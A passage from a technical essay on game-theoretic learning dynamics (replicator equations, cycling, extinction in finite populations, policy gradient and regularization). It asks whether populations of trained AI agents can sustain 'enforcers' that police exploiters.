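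Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved that such circling is typical of a family of learning rules. In each rule, an agent adds up what every action would have earned so far. It then picks the mix of actions that maximizes this total minus a penalty, and the penalty keeps it from relying entirely on the action with the highest total. The choice of penalty determines the rule, and one choice gives the replicator equation. The two players need not use the same rule.

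The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, where both players use all of their strategies. From almost every starting point, the players' policies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. This behavior, called Poincaré recurrence, rules out convergence, but the path need not repeat exactly, and the theorem gives no limit on how long a return takes.

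The proof combines a conserved quantity with a conserved volume. For the replicator equation, the conserved quantity is the sum of the two players' distances from equilibrium, measured by relative entropy. In rock-paper-scissors with ties worth zero, this means the product of all six probabilities, three for each player, never changes. The players cannot reach the equilibrium, where the product is largest, unless they start there. No probability can fall to zero either, because the product would then be zero.

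We can describe each player by the gaps between each action's accumulated payoff and that of one reference action. These gaps change at rates that depend on what the opponent does, not on the player's own mix, so a set of nearby starting points may stretch in one direction and narrow in another, but its volume stays the same.

The constant quantity confines snapshots of that cloud, taken at regular intervals, to a bounded region. The region cannot hold infinitely many separate clouds of equal volume, so two snapshots must overlap. If we run time backwards from both until the earlier one becomes the original cloud, the later one becomes a snapshot that overlaps it. The same argument works for any cloud, however small, so almost every path returns close to where it started.

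Recurrence also holds in networks of agents if each pair of neighbors plays a zero-sum game and the network has an interior equilibrium. If a two-player zero-sum game has no interior equilibrium, strategies that appear in no equilibrium die out, and the players keep moving among the rest unless the game's only equilibrium has each player using a single strategy.

Training an agent against its own current copy requires a separate argument. The theorem covers almost every pair of starting policies, but identical pairs are a vanishingly small fraction of all pairs and could be among the exceptions. Boone and Piliouras (2019) supplied one in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, proving that a single population in a zero-sum game is recurrent if and only if the game has an interior equilibrium, as rock-paper-scissors does. All these results assume continuous time, and with finite steps the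 path drifts outwards.

An agent's performance record might not reveal this cycling. Regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned and what the agent earned. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that average regret over a training time t shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, even as the policies cycle. A developer who monitored only regret would see steady improvement.

### From strategies to parameters

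The theorems above describe how the probabilities of a few fixed strategies change, but training and selection also change the agents themselves, which may differ in thousands of parameters. In *Disc Game Dynamics*, Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) study symmetric zero-sum games among agents described by any list of attributes, such as the parameters of a network. They show that a suitable change of coordinates turns nearly every such game into a sum of copies of one simple game, either exactly or to any desired accuracy.

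In the disc game, each agent is a point in a plane, and an agent at (a, b) earns ab′ − ba′ against an opponent at (a′, b′). Two agents in the same direction from the origin tie, and for given distances from the origin, the advantage is largest when their directions are at right angles. An agent improves fastest against (a′, b′) by moving in the direction (b′, −a′), wherever the agent is. When it trains against a copy of itself, this direction becomes (b, −a), which is always at right angles to its direction from the origin. The agent therefore travels in a circle, always improving against its current opponent but making no lasting progress. If it trains against all its past versions instead, it spirals outwards.

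Selection, which copies successful agents and discards the rest, can produce the same kind of orbit as gradient learning. When a population evolves by the replicator equation, its average position in the new coordinates moves as a single agent would under gradient training, with an adjustment for how spread out the population is. This match holds only in the new coordinates. A gradient step on a network's own parameters may correspond to quite a different step in those coordinates.

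Whether the agents keep cycling depends on how much of the game is transitive and how much cyclic. In a perfectly transitive game, every agent has a rating, and the difference between two agents' ratings determines the result of their match. In a perfectly cyclic game, every agent breaks even on average against the group. Any table of symmetric zero-sum results is the sum of a perfectly transitive game and a perfectly cyclic one.

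Suppose agent A beats B by 4, B beats C by 4 and C beats A by 1. Averaging each agent's results, including a tie against itself, gives ratings of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C.

| Match | Result | Due to ratings | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| B against C | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| C against A | +1 | −2 | +3 |

The cyclic part is strong enough that C beats A despite C's lower rating, so under the replicator equation all three persist and keep cycling. If the ratings were 2, 0 and −2 with the same cyclic part, A would beat both others and take over. Real groups can be mostly transitive and still have exceptions. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues simulated 800 randomly drawn agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that a single attribute roughly predicted which agents would win, with some upsets.

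This analysis omits how much the agents earn, which matters for policing. A symmetric zero-sum game records only one agent's advantage over another. A match between two cooperators who help each other and a match between two exploiters who get nothing both count as ties, although the cooperators earn more and selection would favor them for it.

### Two learners playing rock-paper-scissors

Two agents that learn separately can behave in more complicated ways than a single population. In *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield model agents that each keep a running total of the rewards from each action and use softmax to turn the totals into action probabilities. If the agents learn slowly compared with how often they play, these probabilities follow two coupled replicator equations, in which each agent's payoffs depend on the other's current probabilities.

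The agents play rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A tie is worth ε₁ to one agent and ε₂ to the other. If the two tie payoffs add to zero, the game is zero-sum and recurrence applies. When both were zero, the simulated paths were regular and came close to repeating. When ties were worth 0.5 to one agent and −0.5 to the other, some starting points still gave regular paths, but others gave chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. On one chaotic path, the growth rate reported by Sato and colleagues implies that small differences grew tenfold about every 63 units of time. The agents still return close to their starting policies, but nobody could predict far ahead what they would do in between.

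Games that are not zero-sum lead to the edges, where each agent plays almost nothing but one action at a time. The product of the six probabilities helps explain this. If q is the current probability of a tie, the coupled equations give

d/dt ln(product) = (ε₁ + ε₂)(1 − 3q).

When the tie payoffs add up to less than zero, the product falls whenever ties are rarer than one in three. The agents then approach a heteroclinic cycle with six stages, in which they take turns winning. If the first agent plays rock and the second plays paper, the first switches to scissors, the second answers with rock, the first with paper, and so on. Garrido-da-Silva and Castro (2016) proved in *Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game* that this cycle attracts nearly all nearby starting points if the sum is negative. The agents stay at each successive stage for longer, as in a single population.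 In one simulation by Sato and colleagues, with tie payoffs of −0.1 and 0.05, the stays lengthened only slowly because the payoffs were close to zero-sum.

When the sum is positive, the product rises as ties become rare, which pushes the agents away from the six-stage cycle. At some stages, an agent can also gain by moving to a tie instead of a win. In the simulations, the agents still moved from one near-certain choice to another, but in an irregular order.

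Sato and colleagues also let old rewards fade from the agents' totals, which pulls each agent's probabilities back towards an even mix. In one set of simulations, ties were worth 0.5 to the first agent and −0.3 to the second, whose rewards faded at a rate of 0.01. If the first agent's rewards faded faster than about 0.055, both agents settled on an even mix. At 0.025 their probabilities followed a limit cycle, and at 0.0198 they became chaotic. Moderate memory loss can therefore limit the swings without ending them.

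Sato and Crutchfield expect unpredictability to become the dominant behavior in large groups of varied learners. This would be a problem for anyone relying on agents to police one another, because finding plenty of enforcers in a test would be weak evidence of how many there would be later in training. But the evidence for this prediction comes from two or three agents with three actions each, and applying it to large groups of neural networks is a big extrapolation.

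### Policing games are not zero-sum

The illustrative policing game is not zero-sum, since two cooperators earn 2 each, so the recurrence theorem does not apply. Even in a single population, closed loops require the invasion and decline products to be exactly equal, and in this example they differ. A skeptic could fairly say that perpetual loops occur only when the payoffs happen to balance exactly.

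Half of the proof holds without the zero-sum assumption. If each agent's payoffs depend only on what the other agents do, a set of starting points keeps the same volume as the agents learn. The set therefore cannot shrink to a point, so two agents that learn separately will almost never settle into a mixture of all three strategies, even with payoffs that would lead a single population to settle into one.

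In the policing game with the milder penalty, a single population settles into a mixture of strategies, but two separate agents with the same payoffs move away from that mixture even when they start near it. According to the coupled equations, the average of their two policies approaches the mixture, but any difference between the policies grows at exactly the same rate, so one agent soon polices more than the other. An agent that trains only against its own current copy avoids this because the two policies are always identical.

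Separate learners that don't settle might still follow a regular cycle. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, give a test for this that works with any payoffs and any number of players. They draw a graph in which each point is a combination of strategies, one for each player. An arrow runs from one combination to another if they differ in only one player's strategy and that player gains by switching. A possible cycle is a closed route along the arrows.

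The test then tracks accumulated payoffs around the route, assuming that each player always uses the strategy with the highest total so far, as in fictitious play. At each combination of strategies, the totals change at constant rates until, for one of the players, another strategy catches up with the leader. Each of these stretches can be represented by a matrix, and the product of the matrices represents the whole circuit. The cycle is stable if this product has a single largest eigenvalue, that eigenvalue is greater than 1, and the corresponding pattern of totals takes the players around the route with some time at every combination.

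The eigenvalue is the factor by which the stays lengthen on each circuit, like the factor of eight in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example.

Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that exactly the same cycles are stable under the replicator equation. When the totals are far apart, softmax puts almost all the probability on the leading strategy, so a replicator learner behaves almost like one that uses only that strategy. The two kinds of learner therefore visit the same combinations in the same order, although the replicator learners again follow a heteroclinic cycle rather than a loop of fixed size.

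Some cycles pass the test whatever the sizes of the payoffs. If a cycle has more than four steps and no arrow leads out of it, it attracts nearby learners. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published an example in 1964, a game similar to rock-paper-scissors, and used it to show for the first time that fictitious play can fail to converge. This strongly supports the view that learning agents keep cycling, because small errors in the measured payoffs would not change the conclusion.

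Two agents in the illustrative policing game do not have that security. If they take turns switching to their best replies, they cycle through six combinations of strategies, starting with one cooperating and the other exploiting. But an agent can also gain by a move that leaves this cycle. A cooperator facing an exploiter earns −1, and although it does best by switching to enforcement, which earns 1, it would also gain by exploiting, which earns 0. The sizes of the payoffs therefore matter, and with the original payoffs the six-step cycle fails the test. Exploiting an enforcer loses so much that exploitation falls far behind the other strategies in each agent's total payoffs. When an enforcing agent later faces a cooperator, cooperation overtakes enforcement before exploitation can catch up, and the pair leaves the cycle.

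The two agents still don't settle. The game's only equilibrium uses all three strategies, and it cannot attract the agents because volume stays constant. They should keep changing strategies, but not in that six-step order. For a single policy that trains against copies of itself, the balance between invasion and decline still determines whether the cycling ends.

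## The case that one strategy takes over

In the replicator equation, a strategy can fall to a trillionth of the population and still recover. AI training rarely works like that, because populations of agents are finite, updates come in steps, and a training algorithm usually learns what a strategy earns only when some agent tries it. A cycle could therefore end with one strategy in control, either permanently or at least until training ends. May and Leonard saw this problem in their model of competing species. Barendregt and Thomas (2021), in *Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic stochasticity*, quote them as calling its behavior biologically "nonsense". According to Topaz, May and Leonard noted that one species would take over after a few cycles if the model counted whole individuals.

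### Finite populations

Imitation cannot bring a strategy back once the last agent using it has switched to another. Two strategies then remain, and one beats the other. *Stabilization of biodiversity in the coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors game on complex networks* (2010) notes that this last contest is much shorter than the period in which all three survived.

Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006) showed in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* that strategies die out even when the replicator equation predicts closed loops. The product of the three strategies' shares, which stays constant on a closed loop, helps explain why. Suppose chance is equally likely to move a small share δ of the population from rock to scissors or from scissors to rock. On average, the product of the rock and scissors shares falls by δ², so the product of all three shares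 falls too. Dobrinevski and Frey (2010) calculate in *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models* that the expected value of this three-way product shrinks at a rate of 3/N, where N is the number of agents and every win and loss is worth 1. With 1,000 agents, the expected value halves about every 231 units of time, or roughly every 21 trips around a small loop.

How long all three strategies coexist depends on the payoffs. According to Dobrinevski and Frey, the average time until one disappears grows exponentially with the population size N if the population tends to return to a mixture of the three, in proportion to N if it moves around that mixture in closed loops, and only as the logarithm of N if it spirals away from the mixture.

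Schütt and Claussen (2010), in *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, simulated populations of N agents in which one randomly chosen agent may copy another at each update. Counting N updates as one generation, they found that when the payoffs for wins and losses were equal in size, the first strategy disappeared after an average of 0.54N generations, or 540 generations for 1,000 agents. They also derived an approximate formula for other payoffs. The table applies it to a game in which a win earns 1, a tie earns 0, and an agent copies another with a probability between 25% and 75%, depending on which of them earns more.

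| Agents | Generations if a loss costs 0.8 | If a loss costs 1 | If a loss costs 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 3,800 | 590 | 240 |
| 3,000 | 3.6 million | 1,800 | 300 |

Payoffs that favor coexistence preserve it for longer than any training run would last when there are 3,000 agents, but prolong it by about one generation when there are 30. A developer who selects among a few dozen agents should therefore expect to lose a strategy fairly soon, even if the measured payoffs predict a stable mixture.

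Researchers disagree about how extinction times grow with population size when the population spirals outward. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) reports proportional growth for one model with a heteroclinic cycle, while Schütt and Claussen's formula levels off in large populations. Topaz's simulations fit logarithmic growth better. The median time until the first strategy disappeared rose only from 28 units of replicator time (about 100 generations) with 1,000 agents to 66 units with 100,000 agents.

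### Which strategy survives

The survivor depends on which strategy disappears first.

| First to disappear | What happens next | Survivor | What could still invade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcers | Exploiters displace cooperators | Exploiters | Enforcers |
| Cooperators | Enforcers displace exploiters | Enforcers | Cooperators |
| Exploiters | Cooperators displace enforcers | Cooperators | Exploiters |

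In each case, once one strategy disappears, the strategy it would have displaced takes over. For example, if cooperators die out first, enforcers take over because only cooperators can undercut them.

That was the usual result in Topaz's simulations of democratic backsliding, where the non-punishing public plays the role of cooperators. Non-punishers disappeared first in 74% of runs with 1,000 agents, and enforcers ended up in control in 73%. With 100,000 agents, both figures were 89%. The cycle did not last long before that. In 77% of the 1,000-agent runs, exploiters regained a majority at most once after becoming rare.

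Enforcers did well in these simulations because they were slow to displace exploiters. When nearly everyone was an exploiter, enforcers grew at a rate of only 0.5 while non-punishers declined at a rate of 3. By the time enforcers had become common, the non-punishers that could have displaced them had usually gone. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* describes a similar pattern called the "law of the weakest". In models where the winner of each encounter directly replaces the loser, the strategy that displaces its victims most slowly is the most likely to survive.

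The illustrative policing game should end differently. Its slowest invaders are cooperators, who grow at a rate of 0.5 among enforcers, while exploiters decline there at a rate of 3.5. Suppose cooperators make up 1% of a population of enforcers. They need about nine units of time to become common, while the exploiters' share falls by a factor of about 10¹⁴. In a population of 1,000, the last exploiter would probably be gone within two or three units. Cooperators would then displace the enforcers, leaving a population that cooperates without policing.

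Universal cooperation without enforcers is fragile, even though it looks like a success. If a mutation later produced one exploiter, its descendants could spread through the cooperators because no enforcers would be left to stop them. A developer who saw universal cooperation at the end of a training run would need to know whether any enforcers remained, which a test containing only cooperative agents would not reveal.

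### Drift from finite steps

Training a single policy can push a strategy's probability very close to zero, even though there is no population in which the last agent using that strategy could disappear. Multiplicative weights, the rule that multiplies an action's weight by e^(ηv) after each round, follows the replicator equation only when the step size η is tiny. With larger steps, the learner moves in a straight line where the equation's path curves, so each step takes it slightly farther from the even mixture. Near the center of rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, each step multiplies that distance by about 1 + η²/6. With η = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 416 steps, or in fewer than four circuits.

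In *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, Cheung and Piliouras (2020) prove a more general result for two-player zero-sum games. They follow a cloud of starting points in the space of accumulated payoffs, where the continuous-time proof of recurrence relies on constant volume. With finite steps of size η, the volume grows by a factor of about 1 + Cη² per step, where C is a variance measuring how much each player's comparison of its actions depends on what the other player does. If C stays above some positive minimum, the volume grows exponentially. But when payoffs lie between −1 and 1, no accumulated payoff can change by more than η in a step, so the cloud must fit inside a box that grows much more slowly. Some of its points must therefore leave any region where C stays above that minimum.

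They prove that, under further conditions on the payoffs, both players can reach a state in which each puts almost all its probability on one action. Every mixed policy, including the equilibrium, has starting points arbitrarily close to it that lead to such a state. The theorem requires a sufficiently small step size and no equal payoffs within any row or column of the payoff matrix. It also requires that if each player could use only two of its actions, the gain from switching between them would depend on the opponent's choice. Classical rock-paper-scissors fails the last condition because, if both players can choose only rock or paper, paper earns exactly 1 more than rock whatever the opponent does.

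Cheung and Piliouras give a separate proof for rock-paper-scissors, but it requires an extremely small step size, below about 3 × 10⁻⁵², to guarantee that both players reach 99% probability on a single action. Their simulation, which used a step size of 0.005, is more informative about practical training. After nearly two million steps of learning, they examined a window of 30,000 steps and found 22 separate periods of about 350 steps each in which both players had at least 99.5% of their probability on one action. These periods took up about a quarter of the window.

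The players kept leaving these extremes, so finite steps alone did not produce a permanent takeover. The paper also proves that in some games players can keep reaching and leaving such extremes forever. The proof does not cover rock-paper-scissors, because it requires every payoff to differ from the game's value (the average payoff at equilibrium), and a tie's payoff equals that value.

Random play strengthens the drift. In Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, each agent samples an action and then updates on what each of its actions would have earned against the others' sampled actions. If the step size is fixed and the game has an equilibrium in which every agent uses all its actions with rational probabilities, the fraction of time spent in any region away from the boundary approaches zero, even if the agents start at the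 equilibrium. With only two agents, each ends up playing a single action almost all the time, though that action may change.

Policing games are not zero-sum, so these theorems do not apply to them directly. In the version with the milder penalty, a single population settles into a mixture. A policy trained by multiplicative weights in self-play also settles into that mixture, but only if the step size η is below one third. At a step size of one third, a payoff advantage of 1 raises a strategy's odds by 40% in a single update, which is fast. Finite steps can destabilize a mixture that attracts weakly, but small steps would not have destabilized this mixture.

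### Rare strategies under policy gradient

Ordinary policy gradient makes it much harder for a rare strategy to recover. With softmax, each strategy's parameter changes at the rate xᵢ(vᵢ − v̄), which is its probability times the difference between its payoff and the policy's average payoff. Suppose there are two strategies, and the rare one has probability x and a payoff higher than the common one's by an amount a.

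The average payoff is then xa above what the common strategy earns. The rare strategy earns (1 − x)a more than the average, so its parameter rises at the rate x(1 − x)a. The common strategy earns xa less than the average and has probability 1 − x, so its parameter falls at the same rate. The difference between the two parameters is the logarithm of the rare strategy's odds, x/(1 − x). Therefore

d/dt ln(x/(1 − x)) = 2x(1 − x)a.

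Under the replicator equation, the same quantity grows at rate a, without the factor of 2x(1 − x). That factor is about 0.02 when x is 1% and 0.0002 when x is 0.01%. Natural policy gradient also avoids it.

With a = 1, the time needed to rise from an initial probability x₀ to one half is

½(1/x₀ − 1/(1 − x₀)) + ln((1 − x₀)/x₀).

A strategy that starts at 1% takes about 54 units of time to recover under policy gradient, compared with 4.6 under the replicator equation. If it starts at 0.01%, it takes about 5,000 units, compared with 9.2. Making a strategy a hundred times rarer therefore multiplies its recovery time by nearly a hundred under policy gradient, but adds only 4.6 units under the replicator equation.

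The slowdown also protects failing strategies, because they lose probability more slowly as they become rare. With a payoff disadvantage of 1, a strategy takes 54 units of time to fall from one half to 1%, and it would take just as long to climb back with an equal advantage. Policy gradient is therefore less likely than the replicator equation to drive a strategy to an extremely small probability. The slowdown is a bigger obstacle to a strategy that was already rare when training began, as policing might well be in a policy that has never had a reason to police.

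With three strategies, the most rewarding one can even become rarer. For example, suppose a policy plays the illustrative policing game against copies of itself, cooperating with probability 39%, exploiting with probability 60% and enforcing with probability 1%. Enforcement earns 1.20, exploitation 1.15 and cooperation 0.20, so the average is 0.78. Enforcement would grow at a rate of 0.42 under the replicator equation, but under policy gradient it shrinks at a rate of about 0.04. The parameter for exploitation rises about fifty times as fast as the one for enforcement, because exploitation is sixty times as common and earns nearly as much. Exploitation therefore gains all the probability that cooperation loses, plus a little from enforcement. Enforcement can grow only after cooperation has declined further.

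Hennes and colleagues showed the effect of this slow adaptation in matching pennies, where the learner wins by making the same choice as its opponent. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. Multiplicative weights had nearly constant regret however many rounds there were, while policy gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The researchers then gave the learner a third action that always lost, which a good learner would ignore. Policy gradient's regret now grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds.

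Policy gradient also favors whichever of two equally rewarding strategies is already more common. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves this for strategies with fixed rewards. In the paper's language-model experiment, reinforcement learning reduced the probability of one trained-in policy to zero. If cooperators and enforcers received the same reward and exploiters received less, policy gradient would reduce exploitation while widening the gap in frequency between cooperators and enforcers. If enforcers were the less common of the two, training could eliminate them even if policing didn't lower their reward.

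### Strategies that training rarely samples

These calculations use the exact average payoff of every strategy. In practice, the algorithm usually estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples. If each update uses 16 samples and a strategy has probability 10⁻⁴, the chance that the strategy appears in a given update is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁶, or about 1 in 625. The other updates contain no information about its payoff.

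At a probability of 10⁻⁶, the strategy would have only a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 updates. Softmax never reduces a probability to exactly zero, so the strategy could in principle return, but with a fixed training budget the result would probably be the same as if it had died out.

Some algorithms increase the effect of a rare success. Group relative policy optimization, a method for training language models, samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one response out of 16 uses the rare strategy and earns 1 more than each of the others. The standard deviation is √15/16, or about 0.24, so dividing by it makes the update about 4.1 times as large. If the response earned only 0.01 more, the standard deviation would shrink in proportion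 and the division would make the update about 410 times as large, so the small advantage would have the same effect as the large one.

In very large groups, where the rare strategy nearly always appears, dividing by the standard deviation changes the growth rate of its log-odds from 2x(1 − x)a to 2√(x(1 − x)). With an advantage of 1, a rise from 1% to 50% takes about 10 units of time instead of 54, and a rise from 0.01% to 50% takes about 100 instead of 5,000. The rise from 0.01% is still much slower than under the replicator equation. The benefit is smaller if rewards vary for unrelated reasons, since this raises the standard deviation.

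The division cannot help a strategy that is absent from the group. If all 16 responses use the common strategy and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy does not change. A strategy with probability 10⁻⁴ is absent from more than 99.8% of groups of 16, however much it would have earned.

### Can a network relearn a lost strategy?

A neural network that has stopped policing may still be able to police, because the parameters that supported this behavior could remain largely intact and a small change might bring it back. On this argument, extinction is a poor model of what happens in a network.

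An agent that can still enforce will not necessarily do so, though, and policy gradient can reinforce enforcement only if the agent sometimes enforces. Once it does, the intact ability would speed up recovery because the agent would not have to relearn each step.

Relearning a lost strategy acts like mutation if something keeps producing the strategy regardless of its reward. Random exploration can do this if enforcement takes a single action. An agent that chooses at random among ten actions 1% of the time will penalize another agent in about one decision in a thousand, even if penalizing has never been rewarded. Training on other tasks could have the same effect if it happened to make the agent more inclined to police. So could a developer regularly adding copies of an earlier agent that still policed. In Topaz's simulations, lost strategies kept returning when agents sometimes switched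 strategies at random.

Exploration is much less useful if enforcement takes several steps. An agent might have to inspect a record, identify the exploiter, report it and then refuse to deal with it. If exploration produces each step independently with probability 1%, all four steps occur together on average once in 100 million attempts. Rewards for the individual steps could guide the agent toward the full sequence, but inspecting records without acting on them usually takes time and brings no reward.

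Relearning also fails to act as mutation if agents relearn a strategy only when it already increases their reward. Suppose policing increases an agent's reward only when many agents do it. An agent that polices alone gets less reward than the exploiters around it, so training suppresses policing, and the population remains exploitative even though every agent knows how to police.

Selection among separate agents has a similar limitation. Copying a successful network preserves its unused abilities, but a population descended from an agent that never learned to police has no policing ability to recover. If small random changes produce exploiters more easily than enforcers, universal cooperation would not last long without enforcers, and universal exploitation would be much harder to reverse.

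## The case that training settles into a stable mixture

Training can also stop a cycle without losing any of the strategies. Developers often use methods that pull agents back toward a mixture, such as random exploration, a penalty for straying from a reference model, or a pool of varied opponents. If this pull is stronger than the payoffs' tendency to widen the cycle, cooperators, exploiters and enforcers can coexist, even where each would otherwise dominate in turn for longer and longer.

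### Mutation

Suppose each agent switches to each of the other two strategies at a rate μ, whatever they earn. Strategy i gains agents at the rate μ(1 − xᵢ) and loses them at the rate 2μxᵢ, so its net gain is μ(1 − 3xᵢ). Adding this term gives the replicator-mutator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax) + μ(1 − 3xᵢ).

In symmetrical rock-paper-scissors, the population can still rest at equal shares. To see whether it returns there after a small disturbance, let δᵢ = xᵢ − 1/3 and ignore products of these deviations. The average payoff does not change at this level of approximation, so

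dδ₁/dt = (wδ₂ − lδ₃)/3 − 3μδ₁,

and the other two deviations follow the same pattern. Let D be the sum of the squared deviations. Because the deviations add up to zero, δ₁δ₂ + δ₂δ₃ + δ₃δ₁ equals −D/2, and therefore

dD/dt = 2((l − w)/6 − 3μ)D.

The population returns to equal shares if the mutation rate μ exceeds (l − w)/18. With w = 1 and l = 2, the threshold is about 0.056. That is a high rate, because each agent would switch strategies at random about once every nine units of time, not much longer than the roughly seven units a small loop around the center takes. For a policy trained by multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1, the equivalent would be replacing 1.7% of the policy with an even mixture of the strategies at every step.

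*Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (Mobilia, 2009) derives this threshold and shows that a limit cycle appears below it. In one example, l is 1.225 and the threshold is 0.0125. At a mutation rate of 0.02 the swings die out, and at 0.01 they settle into a cycle that repeats about every 10 time units. At 0.001 each strategy still swings between almost none and almost all of the population, though much faster than it would without mutation. Weak mutation therefore prevents permanent takeovers and stops each strategy's periods of dominance from getting longer, but it doesn't end the cycle.

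The threshold also depends on which strategies mutate into which. *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty, 2023) reports a finding from *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (Toupo and Strogatz, 2015) that the threshold rises to (l − w)/6 if mutation only turns rock into paper and paper into rock. In both cases, the rates along all the mutation routes must add up to more than (l − w)/3.

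The illustrative policing game needs less mutation to stabilize because its mixture repels nearby populations only weakly. Linearizing around its resting point gives a threshold mutation rate of about 0.011, at which each agent switches strategy at random about once every four circuits. The mixture at that threshold is close to the original one, with 61% cooperators, 19% exploiters and 21% enforcers.

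Mutation can also sustain a policing cycle that would otherwise collapse. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied unconditional cooperators, defectors and tit-for-tat players, the enforcers, who lose a little payoff by keeping track of their opponents. Without mutation, defectors take over. With mutation along any one of the six possible routes, some combinations of mutation rate and payoff loss produce a stable limit cycle from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back. This happens even if the only mutation turns tit-for-tat players into unconditional cooperators, so that mutation never creates enforcers. But in that case universal defection is also stable, so the starting mix determines whether the population cycles or collapses. At other parameter values, the starting mix determines whether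 it reaches a stable mixture or collapses.

In Mobilia's simulations of 300 agents, erratic swings persisted even when both the payoffs and mutation favored a stable mixture. A developer who saw such swings in a small population could easily mistake them for a limit cycle. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) shows that random fluctuations in the payoffs can turn an outward spiral into a limit cycle but, unlike mutation, cannot make equal shares stable.

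The way mistakes enter the learning process also matters. The equation above assumes that they occur at a constant rate. Chakraborty and colleagues also examine mistakes that occur in proportion to payoff, as they might if errors arose only when successful agents were copied. Adding the same amount to every payoff then changes the outcome, although it makes no difference in the replicator equation. With w = 1 and l = 2, these mistakes never stabilize equal shares, but if every payoff is 3 higher, a mistake probability above about 3.9% stabilizes them.

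### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Regularization produces a similar pull. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far they have moved, multiplied by a coefficient τ that sets the penalty's strength. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that in language-model training, the reference is usually a model that has been fine-tuned on examples.

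If the reference gives strategy i the probability rᵢ, the penalty changes that strategy's effective payoff from vᵢ to vᵢ − τ ln(xᵢ/rᵢ). Natural policy gradient then follows the replicator equation with these effective payoffs. When the reference is uniform, the penalty adds −τδᵢ to the equation for small deviations, in place of the −3μδᵢ that mutation added. Equal probabilities are therefore stable if τ exceeds (l − w)/6, or about 0.17 with w = 1 and l = 2. Ordinary policy gradient has the same threshold, because near equal probabilities it differs from natural policy gradient only in speed.

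A penalty can also offset the drift that finite steps cause. When wins and losses are equal and the step size is 0.1, a penalty of about 0.017 is enough to cancel it.

However, including a penalty in a training algorithm doesn't guarantee much damping. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents to play the card game Exploding Kittens, with a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. In one run, a rule halved the penalty's strength whenever the policy was well within its target distance from the reference. The strength fell to its minimum of 0.00001 and was at that level for 98% of updates after the first 6,000 games, so the penalty had almost no effect.

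A weak penalty also protects rare strategies less than weak mutation does. Suppose w = 1 and l = 2, and nearly everyone plays rock, so scissors declines at a rate of 2. Mutation at a rate of 0.001 stops the decline when scissors has a share of about 1 in 2,000. A penalty of 0.01 towards a uniform reference would not stop it until the share fell to e⁻²⁰⁰. Training would have stopped sampling scissors long before then.

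A skewed reference also moves the resting point, sometimes in an unwelcome direction. Suppose a developer trains a policy on the illustrative policing game, using as the reference a fine-tuned model that cooperates with probability 98%, exploits with 1% and enforces with 1%. Setting the effective payoffs equal gives these mixtures.

| Penalty τ | Cooperates | Exploits | Enforces | The mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
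| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% | repels |
| 0.1 | 56% | 32% | 12% | attracts |
| 0.2 | 61% | 35% | 4% | attracts |
| 0.5 | 93% | 7% | 0.5% | attracts |
| 1 | 97% | 3% | 0.6% | attracts |

A moderate penalty that pulls the policy towards a very cooperative reference model ends the cycle but increases exploitation. The penalty favours cooperating over enforcing, so enforcing does as well as cooperating only when there are more exploiters to catch. The policy stays close to the reference only when the penalty is large compared with the differences in payoff. The mixture it settles into then mostly reflects the developer's choice of reference and includes hardly any enforcers.

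### What the convergence proofs cover

In zero-sum games, even weak mutation is enough to make the players' policies settle. *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki, 2022) adds mutation to the family of learning rules that Mertikopoulos and colleagues had shown to cycle. Mutation moves each player's probabilities towards a reference mixture at a rate m. For one member of the family, this gives the replicator-mutator equation, and the players' current policies approach a single resting point exponentially fast. At that point, the two players together could gain at most 2m by changing their policies. Without mutation, only the average policy is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. Earlier work had proved that the final policy converges under optimistic rules, which give extra weight to the latest payoffs, but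 for multiplicative weights the proven rates of convergence applied only to games with a single equilibrium.

The proof works for any positive m because a zero-sum game in continuous time has no outward push for the mutation to overcome. But the resting point is an equilibrium of the original game only if the reference is one too. Abe and colleagues therefore propose copying the current policy into the reference at regular intervals. In their simulations, the algorithm converged even when players saw only the payoffs of the actions they took, while two standard algorithms without mutation did not.

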